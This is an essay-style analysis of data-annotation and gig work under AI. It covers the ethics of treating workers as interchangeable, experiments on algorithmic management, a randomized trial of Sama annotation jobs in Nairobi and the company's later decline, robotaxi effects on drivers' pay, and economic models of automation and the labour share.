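Treating workers like machine parts can mean several things, some worse than others. In *Objectification*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995) lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing, none of which implies any of the others. Her examples come from sexual relationships, but four of the seven apply to this kind of work: using someone as a tool (instrumentality), treating them as interchangeable (fungibility), treating them as having no will of their own (denial of autonomy), and ignoring their experience and feelings (denial of subjectivity). She also points out that objects differ, since a ballpoint pen is a replaceable tool but nobody would swap one Monet painting for another.

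Being a tool for someone else's purposes is the weakest of the four complaints, because every job involves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use customers to get tips while customers use them to get food. Immanuel Kant's rule was that we must never treat people *merely* as means. His example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. The lender cannot share the borrower's aim, because he would not have lent the money had he known it.

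An annotator who labels street photographs for an agreed price passes this test, since she knows roughly what the buyer wants and the buyer knows she wants the money. A buyer who posts tasks intending to reject good work and keep the answers fails it, for the same reason as the borrower. A buyer who rejects an answer because of a badly designed vote is in between, since he is being unfair but hasn't deceived anyone.

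Secrecy about the client is a harder case. On the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, I treat you merely as a means if my behaviour prevents you from choosing whether to contribute to my aim. An annotator who would refuse to help build weapons can't do so if she doesn't know who the client is. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain, which also deprives him of that choice but doesn't seem to wrong him. One proposed repair is that secrecy treats a person merely as a means only if they have a right to choose. On that view, it matters whether annotators have a right to know what they are helping to build. They seem to have that right when many people would object to the work on moral grounds, as with weapons, but hiding a shop's unreleased product from competitors seems harmless.

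On another reading of Kant, you can't share an aim that would defeat one of your own unless you're willing to give yours up. A video editor who trains AI to do her job but wants to go on editing can't consistently want the developer to automate editing. On this reading, the developer would wrong her even if it told her everything and paid her well, which seems too strict. She may reasonably think that her few hundred ratings make no difference to whether editing survives, and that she might as well take the money.

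The evidence supports the charge that workers who do small tasks on open platforms are treated as interchangeable. It doesn't support the charge for lawyers whom companies choose for their credentials, or for office staff whose supervisors have known them for years. Even on open platforms, buyers are partly wrong to assume that workers are interchangeable. Harvey and colleagues cite research on widely used language benchmarks in which a model could predict which annotator had written an example, although the buyers had treated the annotators as equivalent.

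Interchangeability can also protect workers. An Amazon vice-president told Irani that hiding workers' identities keeps buyers from discriminating by race or gender. The argument is serious, because someone whom employers reject for her accent or disability can do a task for a buyer who knows only her ID. Simple interfaces may bring work to many such people, but a search found no study measuring how many. Anonymity doesn't end discrimination by country. At one meetup, Irani heard engineers joke about blocking anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch Indian workers who had misreported their location.

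Defenders of platforms also reply that nobody forces anyone to take part. That fairly answers part of the complaint about autonomy but, like the argument from flexible hours, it is much weaker for people who depend on income from the platform. It doesn't address the work itself, where workers usually can't object that a question is badly worded. Asia had even less freedom, since he couldn't end a conversation that distressed him.

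The strongest charge is that companies ignore workers' experience. Examples include unanswered complaints, programs that record honest disagreement as error, and a moderator's counselling that stops two weeks after the job ends. But companies don't always deny that workers have minds. Some pay for workers' preferences and reject AI-generated answers because they want to know what people think. Asia's employer depended on his ability to sense what a lonely stranger wanted to hear. Tarasenko-Struc (2021) discusses the philosopher Kate Manne's similar point that attitudes that look like objectification often rely on the victim's humanity. In annotation, buyers want workers' feelings and judgement as part of the product, but tend to disregard them when attending to them would cost money.

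Kant also thought contempt was wrong even when nobody is being used. Jeff Howe, who wrote a book on crowdsourcing, illustrated a blog post about Mechanical Turk work with a picture of an ape at a keyboard, which Irani reproduces. One picture can't show how most buyers think, and Howe himself was uneasy about such work, but it would be hard to make that joke about people he met every day.

### What experiments find

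Psychologists have tested whether management by software changes how people see each other. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 3,153 participants. In one, about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. The researchers randomly assigned them to guidance and evaluation by an algorithm or by a person, then asked them to advise others on writing slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, according to TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024). The two groups' slogans were about equally good.

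Granulo and Caprioli attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people managed by an algorithm become more inclined to see others as things. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the algorithm reduced the advice, but the explanation is less certain because researchers can't observe that attitude directly. In another of the studies, workers were less willing to help when algorithms evaluated their performance, but not when algorithms did scheduling and planning. Having a human manager use the algorithm didn't remove the effect. In a survey of logistics workers, those who had regular contact with colleagues were less affected, and annotators who work alone at home have little such contact.

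Other experiments have had mixed results on how workers react to AI management. HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments with nearly 700 people, in which those who faced AI decisions about promotion or performance felt less committed to the organisation and more inclined to quit. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in workers' performance, motivation or sense of fairness. People surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing managers with AI. The idea may bother people less in practice, or a short online task may matter too little for workers to care who manages it.

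Across eight studies with 5,923 participants in total, Stanley and Kay (2024), in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, found that people objected less to the exploitation of workers who seemed to lack emotion and warmth. An interface that shows a buyer only a worker's ID and completion time gives no sign of either. The studies didn't test annotation platforms, but they make it plausible that the way platforms present workers affects how buyers treat them.

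The remaining defence is that many workers would rather be managed by software than by a supervisor. Sugitani, Togawa and Motoki (2025) found that employees who feel socially excluded prefer evaluation by an algorithm, and people who expect prejudice from a manager may well prefer it too. But the Indian gig workers mostly wanted a person to settle disputes.

But a preference for software doesn't show that the software treats workers well. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people make a tool in the video game Minecraft over three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers gave the top rating 46% of the time. A rule-based AI manager gave it 1% of the time and rated nearly everyone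 intermediate, so its workers earned an average of 18 cents a round, compared with 29 cents under human managers. Workers under the AI manager felt no less fairly treated and stayed just as motivated.

Workers did feel less fairly treated and less motivated under a harsher AI manager, which paid 11 cents a round. The sessions were short and the workers couldn't talk to each other, so a real workforce might notice the low pay sooner. But resentment is one of the things that stops human managers from cutting pay too far. If workers see the same cut as impartial when software makes it, a company can pay them less and hear fewer complaints.

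## How annotation jobs compare with the alternatives, and how long they last

A badly paid job can still be the best one available to the person who takes it. Surveys of annotators cannot show whether this is true of annotation, because they leave out people who wanted the same work and did not get it. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) studied both groups in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. They followed 1,115 young people who had applied for a free course at the outsourcing firm Sama, and chose at random who got the course and who also got a chance of a job there.

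### The Sama trial

The course, AI 101, took five hours a day for ten days and taught basic digital skills, annotation tasks and job hunting. Applicants had to be 18 to 35, with a high school certificate and good English, and Sama recruited them through community groups in low-income settlements. Their average age was 24, half were women, and about 60% were unemployed when they joined the study, which began in 2017. The researchers put them into three groups:

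- **Control (281 people).** They got no place on the course, and heard that they couldn't apply again for a year or two.
- **Training only (286).** They took the course but learned at the start that Sama would not consider them for a job. They could apply anywhere else.
- **Training plus referral (548).** They took the course, and Sama then considered them for its annotation centre, where they still had to pass interviews.

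The third group is so large because Sama won a big client contract during the study. For three months, Sama needed staff and wanted every trainee to be eligible for a job.

Interviewers phoned people about 16 months after they joined and again after about two and a half years. The second survey produced these results:

| | Control group average | Effect of training plus referral | Effect of training only |
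|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, in Kenyan shillings | 13,440 | +4,973 (37%) | +2,033 (15%), not distinguishable from zero |
| Unemployment | 30% | −10 percentage points | −1 point, not distinguishable from zero |
| Weekly hours of work | 27.3 | +6.0 (22%) | +0.7, not distinguishable from zero |

The gain in earnings was 60% for women and 26% for men. Part of that difference arises because women without an offer earned less than men without one, about 10,000 shillings a month compared with 13,700 in the first survey. The referral group also rated their life satisfaction half a rung higher on a ten-rung ladder. They had 59% more in savings, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from a research network that runs trials of this kind.

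Most of the extra earnings came from working more hours. If earnings rise by 37% and hours by 22%, earnings per hour rise by only about 12%. This is a rough estimate from group averages, but it is consistent with conditions in a city where the usual alternative to a Sama job was a few hours of casual work or none. Informal jobs made up 83.6% of employment in Kenya in 2018, according to J-PAL.

After 16 months, the people who had only taken the course were doing slightly worse than the control group on every measure of work, though the difference was clear on only one measure of earnings. Atkin and colleagues think the course raised people's hopes of a technology job without giving them a way to get one, so some of them held out for one. By the second survey the men had settled for other work and caught up, but the women had not. Waiting for jobs at Sama doesn't seem to explain the result,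 although the training-only group had heard that Sama might consider them after about a year, which it never did. If they had been waiting, people interviewed well after that year should have been recovering, but they were doing worse than those interviewed earlier.

### What the comparison measures

The trial compares people who got a referral with people who did not, whether or not they ever worked at Sama. Only about half of the referral group ever did, and 37% were working there at the time of each survey. Comparing only Sama's staff with the control group would be misleading, because Sama picked its staff through several rounds of vetting, and people who pass interviews would probably have earned more anyway.

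The effect of holding the job is therefore larger than 37%, and the published figures allow a rough estimate:

1. Averaged over everyone in the group, the referral raised earnings by 4,973 shillings a month.
2. It raised the share of people who had ever worked at Sama by 50 percentage points.
3. If all of the gain went to those people, each of them gained 4,973 ÷ 0.50, or about 9,900 shillings a month. That is 74% of what the average person in the control group earned.

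The third step assumes that the course and the referral had no effect on people who never worked at Sama, which is reasonable given the weak results for training alone.

The job was still very badly paid by the standards of rich countries. Sama's entry-level staff received an average of $301 a month including benefits for about 22 nine-hour shifts, or roughly $1.50 an hour. This was about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

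Random assignment makes the trial strong evidence about its participants, but Sama was a favourable case. It was a partner in the research, and a firm with worse conditions would have had less reason to agree to a trial. Its annotators were employees with health care and a pension, so the results are weak evidence about people who label pictures on Clickworker or Mechanical Turk without a contract. Sama was also expanding. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recalls the company saying in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. If so, it may have paid higher wages than client revenue alone would have covered.

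About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya imposed pandemic restrictions in March 2020, when the control group's income fell sharply and Sama's staff continued their jobs from home. Excluding those interviews leaves the gain in earnings about the same but reduces the gain in hours from six a week to about four. The 16-month results are less reliable than the later ones because the response rate was 29 percentage points lower in the referral group than in the control group. This was partly because interviewers had been phoning people while they were at work.

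The applicants were also not displaced workers. Most were young people without a job and with little formal experience, so the trial compares annotation with the alternatives they had. It doesn't measure how annotation compares with the job a bookkeeper or call-centre agent lost to a chatbot, and such a person might refuse an annotation job that these applicants would accept.

### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

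A formal job offer does not always help poor young people. In *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, Blattman and Dercon (2018) ran a similar trial with five Ethiopian firms that made garments, shoes and drinks or grew flowers and vegetables. The firms were hiring in batches and had more suitable applicants than places. The researchers randomly assigned 947 applicants to receive either a job offer, or $300 and a few days of business training, or nothing. Four in five applicants were women, and the average age was 22.

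The factory jobs brought more and steadier hours, but the wages were low and the conditions risky. Most people quit within months, and many had taken the job only to get through a difficult period. A year later, those who had received an offer were no more likely than the control group to be employed, earned no more, and reported more serious health problems.

Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, followed up after five years. The harm to health was gone, and the job offer had still not raised incomes. It had given people three more months of factory experience on average but had not led to better jobs, and only one in six were still in factory work. The $300 grant had raised earnings a good deal in the first year, but that gain had also disappeared.

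Because the Nairobi and Ethiopian studies have such similar designs, their different results suggest that the benefit at Sama came from that employer's pay and conditions, not from formal employment as such. How long people stayed is consistent with this, since the average entry-level worker at Sama stayed 25 months, while most of the Ethiopians left as soon as they found something less rigid and less risky. Results may vary even among factories. Blattman and colleagues mention another Ethiopian trial, with different firms and applicants, in which factory jobs did raise earnings in the short run.

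The Ethiopian grants looked successful after one year but not after five, which is also a reason for caution about Sama. Its trial stopped after two and a half years, when more than a third of the referral group still worked there.

### What flexible hours are worth

Sama's staff worked fixed shifts in an office. Platforms offer less security but let people choose their hours, and a fair comparison has to include the value of that flexibility.

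The best-known estimate comes from *The Value of Flexible Work*, a 2019 paper by Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier and their co-authors, which used hour-by-hour records of Uber drivers. It models each driver as having a lowest acceptable rate for each hour of the week, which can change. Suppose a driver would work on a quiet evening for $10 an hour but wants $30 to drive when her children come home from school, and Uber pays $20 at both times. On a fixed shift covering both hours, she earns $40 for time she values at $40, so she gains nothing. If she can choose, she works only in the evening and is $10 better off, although she earns half as much. The paper found that, by this measure, drivers gained more than twice as much from driving as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Chen had earlier led economic research at Uber. The data also predate the fall in drivers' hourly earnings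 that followed dynamic pricing in Britain.

An experiment with applicants for US call-centre jobs, published in 2017, gives a different impression. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered each applicant a choice between two versions of the job with different working arrangements and randomly varied pay. Most applicants would not give up any pay to set their own hours. The average applicant would give up about 8% of their pay to work from home, and about 20% to avoid a job in which the employer sets the schedule at short notice.

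The two findings are compatible, since people who sign up to drive for Uber are likely to be those who value flexibility most. Annotators are probably a mixture. Those on Outlier who already have a salary are like the Uber drivers, while the mother in Caracas who logs in at 4 a.m. has something closer to a schedule set at short notice. If annotators valued regular hours as the call-centre applicants did, $5 an hour for work that turns up without warning would be worth about $4 an hour on a regular schedule. Venezuelans may not share the American applicants' preferences, but there is little reason to think that people who depend on the money mind unpredictable hours less.

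### What became of Sama

In January 2023 Sama gave up moderating content for Facebook and cut about 200 jobs. It told TIME that it wanted to become the leading annotator of computer vision data, the images and video used to train software to recognise things. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group critical of both Sama and Majorel, the firm that appeared to be taking over the moderation work, said that Majorel's base pay looked to be about half of Sama's. If that is right, workers who lose a job at one firm may find a worse one at the next.

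Sama was still vulnerable after concentrating on annotation, because it depended on a few clients. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 the company issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on a contract that Meta had ended. Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work there. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said that changes in client programmes were standard in the industry.

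Part of the work was labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, two Swedish newspapers had recently reported that workers in Nairobi routinely reviewed what the glasses recorded, some of which showed people undressing or having sex. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that the workers got six days' notice and presents the cancellation as a result of their speaking out. The order of events fits that explanation, but it would also fit Meta moving the footage elsewhere to limit a privacy scandal, and in either case the annotators lost their jobs because of a decision they had no part in.

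In November 2026 TIME reported, based on a letter to creditors it had seen, that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets (Perrigo 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama blamed lawsuits in the letter, but it must also have been hurt by losing, seven months earlier, a contract that had supported a large share of its Nairobi staff.

Sama, the employer in the best trial of annotation jobs, went out of business within about six years of the trial's last survey. This doesn't cancel the gains workers had already made. If the job added 9,900 shillings a month for 25 months, a typical worker gained about 250,000 shillings, or roughly $2,400 at the exchange rate of the time. But the estimate applies to people who joined while Sama was growing. Someone who joined at the start of 2026 got a few months' wages and then had to compete for work with more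 than a thousand people who had the same experience.

### Whether the skills carry over

Sama originally promised that annotation would lead to better jobs. Vota recalls the company saying in 2017 that it wanted workers to move on within two years, and that their incomes rose fourfold after four years. It matters less that annotation jobs are short if they teach skills that other employers pay for.

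By the trial's second survey, people who had worked at Sama and left were earning around 8,200 shillings a month more than the control group. Atkin and colleagues suggest that other employers valued the experience, and that having had a good job let people be choosier about the next one. But former staff were also about as likely to be unemployed as the control group. Some leavers seem to have moved into well-paid jobs while others went back to having no work.

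Vota points out that the exits in this part of the evidence are not random, because people choose when to leave. Those who resign after getting a better offer make the skills look more valuable than they are. They also left one at a time, and nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 workers leave at once. Vota, now a critic, promoted this kind of work in 2011 as a way out of poverty.

Sama's own records reveal little about what happened to its former workers. An outside audit in 2016 found that only 32% of the former workers in its sample had completed the company's follow-up survey, and a later claim that 85% of former workers went on working or studying came from the same kind of survey. If the response rate was similar, the true figure could be anywhere from about 27% (85% of 32%) to 95%, depending on what happened to the people who didn't answer. Those who are doing badly are usually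 the hardest to reach.

The benefit of an annotation job may come more from the work record than from the skills learned. Knowing how to draw boxes around pedestrians is useful mainly to other annotation firms, while a record of turning up on time to an office and a reference from a formal employer are useful almost anywhere, particularly to someone who has never had a formal job. That would explain why ten days of training had no effect without the job, since the course could teach annotation but couldn't provide a reference. It would also mean that experienced workers gain least. A laid-off journalist who rates chatbot answers already has a work history, and gains only the money and some familiarity with AI.

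### Models that label data

Annotation has an unusual weakness as a long-term job, because the finished work helps to train software that can do the next batch. For images, the process usually goes like this:

1. People label an initial set of pictures, and engineers train a model on them.
2. The model labels new pictures and attaches a confidence score to each label.
3. Software accepts the labels above a chosen score and sends the rest to people.
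4. People correct those, and the corrections go into training the next version.

Suppose a client has 100,000 pictures to label each month, and its first model can label about 60% of them with high confidence, leaving 40,000 for the annotators. If the next version can do this for about 80%, the annotators get 20,000, half as much work, unless the client doubles the number of pictures. The remaining pictures are also the hard ones, such as a cyclist half hidden behind a van in the rain. If the client set the piece rate for ordinary pictures, the annotators now earn less per hour.

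Text annotation changed faster, because a chatbot can classify a comment without special training. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on tasks such as identifying the topic of a tweet or the position it took. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, and it cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost. The study still depended on human annotators, because it measured accuracy against labels from trained assistants.

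Many tasks have no right answer, and the buyer wants a range of human opinions. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could take one person's place in a group of annotators without anyone being able to tell from the results. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators disagree on 20% of comparisons and guessing would make them disagree on 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. The researchers replaced each person in turn with the model, recalculated alpha, and tested whether the change was small enough to ignore.

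The model passed the test on a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on labels from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result means the test couldn't establish that the model was equivalent to a person, which doesn't show that it was worse. The film result may overstate the model's ability, because people disagree so much about films that an extra opinion hardly stands out. Models have also improved since the test.

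If a buyer pays three people to judge each item and finds that a model can replace any one of them, it can pay two people instead and cut the human work by a third, whether or not it believes the model understands the question.

Some of the cuts since 2025 follow this pattern. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 people, around a third of its annotation team, Business Insider reported. xAI told them it was reducing the number of general "AI tutors" and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. The same month, WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who rated the answers of Google's AI products had lost their work at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' judgements to train a system to do the rating automatically.

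Not every mass cut has this cause. Meta's break with Sama came after a dispute about footage, and Mercor's project for Meta ended without a clear explanation. Sudden client decisions seem to have removed at least as many annotation jobs as better models have. The two are hard to separate from outside, because a client that no longer needs much labelling has less reason to put up with a troublesome supplier.

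The move towards experts protects some annotators for now. Models that can already sort tweets can still learn from tax lawyers, and Mercor's payouts show that developers will spend heavily on such people. But expert work is open to the same process. Katya, the content marketer whose Mercor project lasted only days, was writing detailed lists of what makes an answer good. Once a developer has such a list, a model can use it to grade thousands of answers, so the developer needs fewer hours of expert work on that subject. Demand for experts then depends on new subjects and harder questions turning up quickly enough, as they have so far.

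### Robotaxis and drivers' earnings

Drivers face a more visible version of the same problem. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provided about 400,000 paid rides a week in half a dozen American cities in early 2026, after quadrupling its trips in 2025. Quartz reported then that Waymo expected to pass a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

The first evidence on pay comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks the earnings of ride-hailing drivers. Drivers' hourly pay fell by between 3.8% and 6.9% in a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, all of which had robotaxis. In markets without them it rose by 1.0%, according to the drivers' newsletter The Rideshare Guy. This gap of five to eight points is consistent with robotaxis taking passengers, but it is small enough to have other causes. Uber drivers in Britain, where there were no robotaxis,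 had a larger fall in pay after dynamic pricing was introduced. Waymo also did not choose its cities at random.

Gridwise's later figures, which add Atlanta and cover the two years to mid-2026, are harder to interpret. The share of fares that platforms kept fell by 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities, including a 46% fall in San Francisco, while it rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. Bonus pay per trip rose by 186% in the five cities, against 41% nationally. Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else in those markets. A plausible explanation is that Uber and Lyft are giving up some of their margin to keep fares competitive and drivers on the road.

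Drivers can earn less even when the platform takes a smaller share of the fare. In an invented example, the platform keeps 25% of a $20 fare and the driver gets $15. If competition from Waymo pushes the fare down to $17 and the platform cuts its share to 15%, the driver gets $14.45. If she also waits longer between trips, her hourly earnings fall further. Replacing part of the fare with bonuses also makes drivers' income less predictable, as it did for the grocery riders in Delhi.

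Waymo had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a human driver by March 2026, and a drivers' union there says its members' incomes are falling. The union has no combined figures, only anecdotes and screenshots that members share in a WhatsApp group, and its representative accepted that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs might be partly responsible (Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026)). Payment records like those British drivers obtained from Uber would be much better evidence.

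How quickly robotaxis displace drivers depends partly on how companies that use both divide trips between them. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that a badly managed transition could leave passengers with poorer service and drivers with lower incomes. A robotaxi costs its owner nearly as much standing still as moving, so a platform will be tempted to send it first. Human drivers then wait longer for trips, and some quit. When demand exceeds what the robotaxis can handle, as on a rainy Friday night, too few drivers are left to make up the difference.

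Complete replacement of drivers seems further off. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) cites George Washington University research co-authored by Leah Kaplan, who points out that people forget what drivers do besides driving. Helping a passenger with a wheelchair would be one example. But drivers can lose a good deal of income long before robotaxis replace all of them.

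Some of Sama's clients were building self-driving vehicles, so annotators in Nairobi helped make the cars that now compete with drivers in Atlanta. That competition may also hurt workers in other trades. Laid-off Americans who could drive for Uber got through the gap between jobs with less debt, and Uber could serve as a fallback because it accepted almost anyone with a suitable car at any time. If robotaxis leave fewer trips for new drivers, people who lose office jobs to AI will have a weaker fallback than people who lost jobs a decade ago, and more of them will have to accept whatever annotation pays.

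## Whether automation widens the divide between those who gain and those who lose

When a company automates a task, the money it saves goes to its owners as profit, to customers as lower prices, to the remaining staff as higher pay, or to governments as tax. Surveys of annotators and drivers can't show how the saving is split, because they don't cover most of the people who receive it. Economists look at the whole economy instead, and many start from a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers such as *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

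### The task model

In this model, producing anything takes a range of tasks. Firms give each task to people or to capital, meaning machines and software, depending on which does it more cheaply. Better technology changes the demand for workers in three ways:

- **Displacement.** Capital takes over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the labour share, the part of an economy's income that is paid for work.
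- **Productivity.** Output gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things. Firms then need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- **Reinstatement.** New tasks appear in which people do better than machines, which raises the labour share.

A chatbot at a support desk can take over the simple questions that agents used to answer. It can also add work for agents, because cheaper support helps the company win customers whose harder problems still need a person, and somebody has to check the chatbot's answers.

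The effect on pay follows from a formula that is true by definition:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 a year and the labour share is 0.65, so average pay is $65,000. Automation raises output per worker by 5%, to $105,000, and lowers the labour share to 0.60. Average pay falls to $63,000, about 3% less. Owners' income per worker rises from $35,000 to $42,000, so they receive all $5,000 of the extra output and another $2,000 that used to go to workers. With a labour share of 0.60, output per worker would have to rise by 0.65/0.60 − 1, or about 8.3%, to keep average pay at $65,000.

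Automation harms workers most when it replaces many people and saves little money. A phone menu that costs only slightly less than a receptionist takes her job but barely lowers prices for customers. A technology that cut costs in half would also take her job, but it would leave customers with far more to spend on other people's work.

### Annotation as a new task

Annotation looks like a clear case of reinstatement, since nobody drew boxes around pedestrians for a living until engineers needed labelled images to train models. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimate that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had types of job that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, the new jobs were mostly middle-paid production and clerical work, but since then they have been mostly well-paid professional work or low-paid services. Annotation fits the later pattern, since it includes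 both well-paid lawyers and low-paid workers who sort search results.

The data annotation industry is also very small. According to Scale AI's own report, it had about 9,000 full-time jobs in the US, or roughly one in every 18,000 US jobs. It would have to grow enormously to offset even a modest loss of office work.

Annotation creates demand for labour now, but it also trains software that may later reduce demand for annotators and other workers. The task model can account for this only if it includes the tasks that the trained software eventually takes over, and nobody knows how many there will be.

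None of this makes annotation bad for the person doing it, as the Nairobi trial showed. But it's a poor replacement for the jobs AI removes, because there is so little of it and it tends not to last.

### The labour share and wages under past automation

Labour's share of income has fallen in many countries, though by how much depends on the measure. The ILO estimated in 2024 that the global share had dropped by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, to 52.3%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for non-farm businesses stayed above 60% until the early 2000s, then fell to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. Most of the US decline happened before AI chatbots were widely used.

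Self-employment makes the labour share harder to interpret. A ride-hailing driver's income is partly pay for driving and partly a return on the car, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that about a third of the published fall in the US labour share came from how statisticians did this. If gig work grows, the labour share will become a less reliable measure of what workers get.

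Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how much of the change came from automation. If an industry's labour share falls by more than changes in wages and machine prices can explain, they count the rest as displacement. They count an unexplained rise as reinstatement, meaning that new tasks have raised the demand for labour. In the United States, the two almost cancelled out between 1947 and 1987, when displacement lowered labour demand by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%.

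The method attributes whatever is left over to automation, so it can mistake other causes of a fall in an industry's labour share, such as weaker unions, for automation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that policy decisions favouring employers explain most of the slow growth in US wages, and that technology explains little of it. The institute has close ties to unions, but the argument deserves weight, particularly for annotation, where buyers on some platforms can cut pay without losing many workers. Bargaining power may also affect how much automation harms workers, so both explanations could be true.

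Automation seems to have had a larger effect on the gaps between groups of workers. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative wages among groups, often men without a degree, that had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. In a later paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, they argue that the losses were so large partly because firms gain most by automating jobs that pay more than the same people could earn elsewhere. For example, a firm that pays a union machinist $30 an hour saves $5 an hour by switching to a machine that costs $25, while the machinist loses $12 an hour if the next-best job pays $18. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that losses of this kind offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation since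 1980.

### How much workers recover by moving

When an occupation's pay falls, its workers can move to other occupations, but Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimates that moving recovers only about 20% of the wage loss. If an occupation's pay falls by $5,000 a year relative to others, its workers get back about $1,000 on average by moving.

Fan's explanation is that new technology affects clusters of similar jobs. He mapped 862 US occupations by how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill each requires, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of their 19,200 tasks AI could do. The tasks it identified were concentrated in jobs that need cognitive skills. A bookkeeper can most easily become a payroll clerk or an insurance clerk, but AI threatens those jobs too. She could avoid this by becoming a plumber, but her experience would be worth little in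 that job.

In a version of the model where people look ahead and change occupation over time, they recover less of their losses when automation is faster. They recover about half under gradual automation like that of recent decades, and about a third if AI reaches the same scale by 2030. The AI figures are simulations based on GPT-4o's assessments of what AI can do, but the estimates of how readily people switch occupation come from decades of US data on past automation.

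Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026) shows how faster automation can hurt workers even when the total amount of automation is fixed. His model limits retraining capacity because it takes time to add instructors and training places. He compares two paths to the same final level of adoption. The slow path takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of that level, and the fast path takes 4.4. On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% on the fast path, because longer queues for retraining lead more people to give up and retire or claim disability benefits.

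Getting the gains sooner also has value. By his accounting, the faster path is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who leave work, or 12% counting only market output. Each displaced worker also lengthens the queue for everyone else, a cost that firms don't weigh. At the peak of the slow path, one more displacement costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. The model's results are sensitive to retraining capacity, which few countries measure.

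Young people have more room to adjust to automation than workers already established in a trade. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses online career profiles to model how people use skills from one job in the next. New workers respond to automation by choosing different first jobs, which reduces its effect on relative wages in the long run. But automating a junior job can also lead to more automation higher up the same career ladder, so a new worker who avoids an exposed starting job may also be avoiding automation later in that career.

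### A smaller share of a larger economy

If AI makes the economy grow fast enough, workers as a group can gain even though their share of income falls. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examines this by extending the task model to 2030 under three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. GDP ends up 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one.

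Income shifts from workers towards investors in every scenario described in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the most extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. But 45% of an economy that is 32% larger is about 60% of the original one, so workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, calls this the central point of his research.

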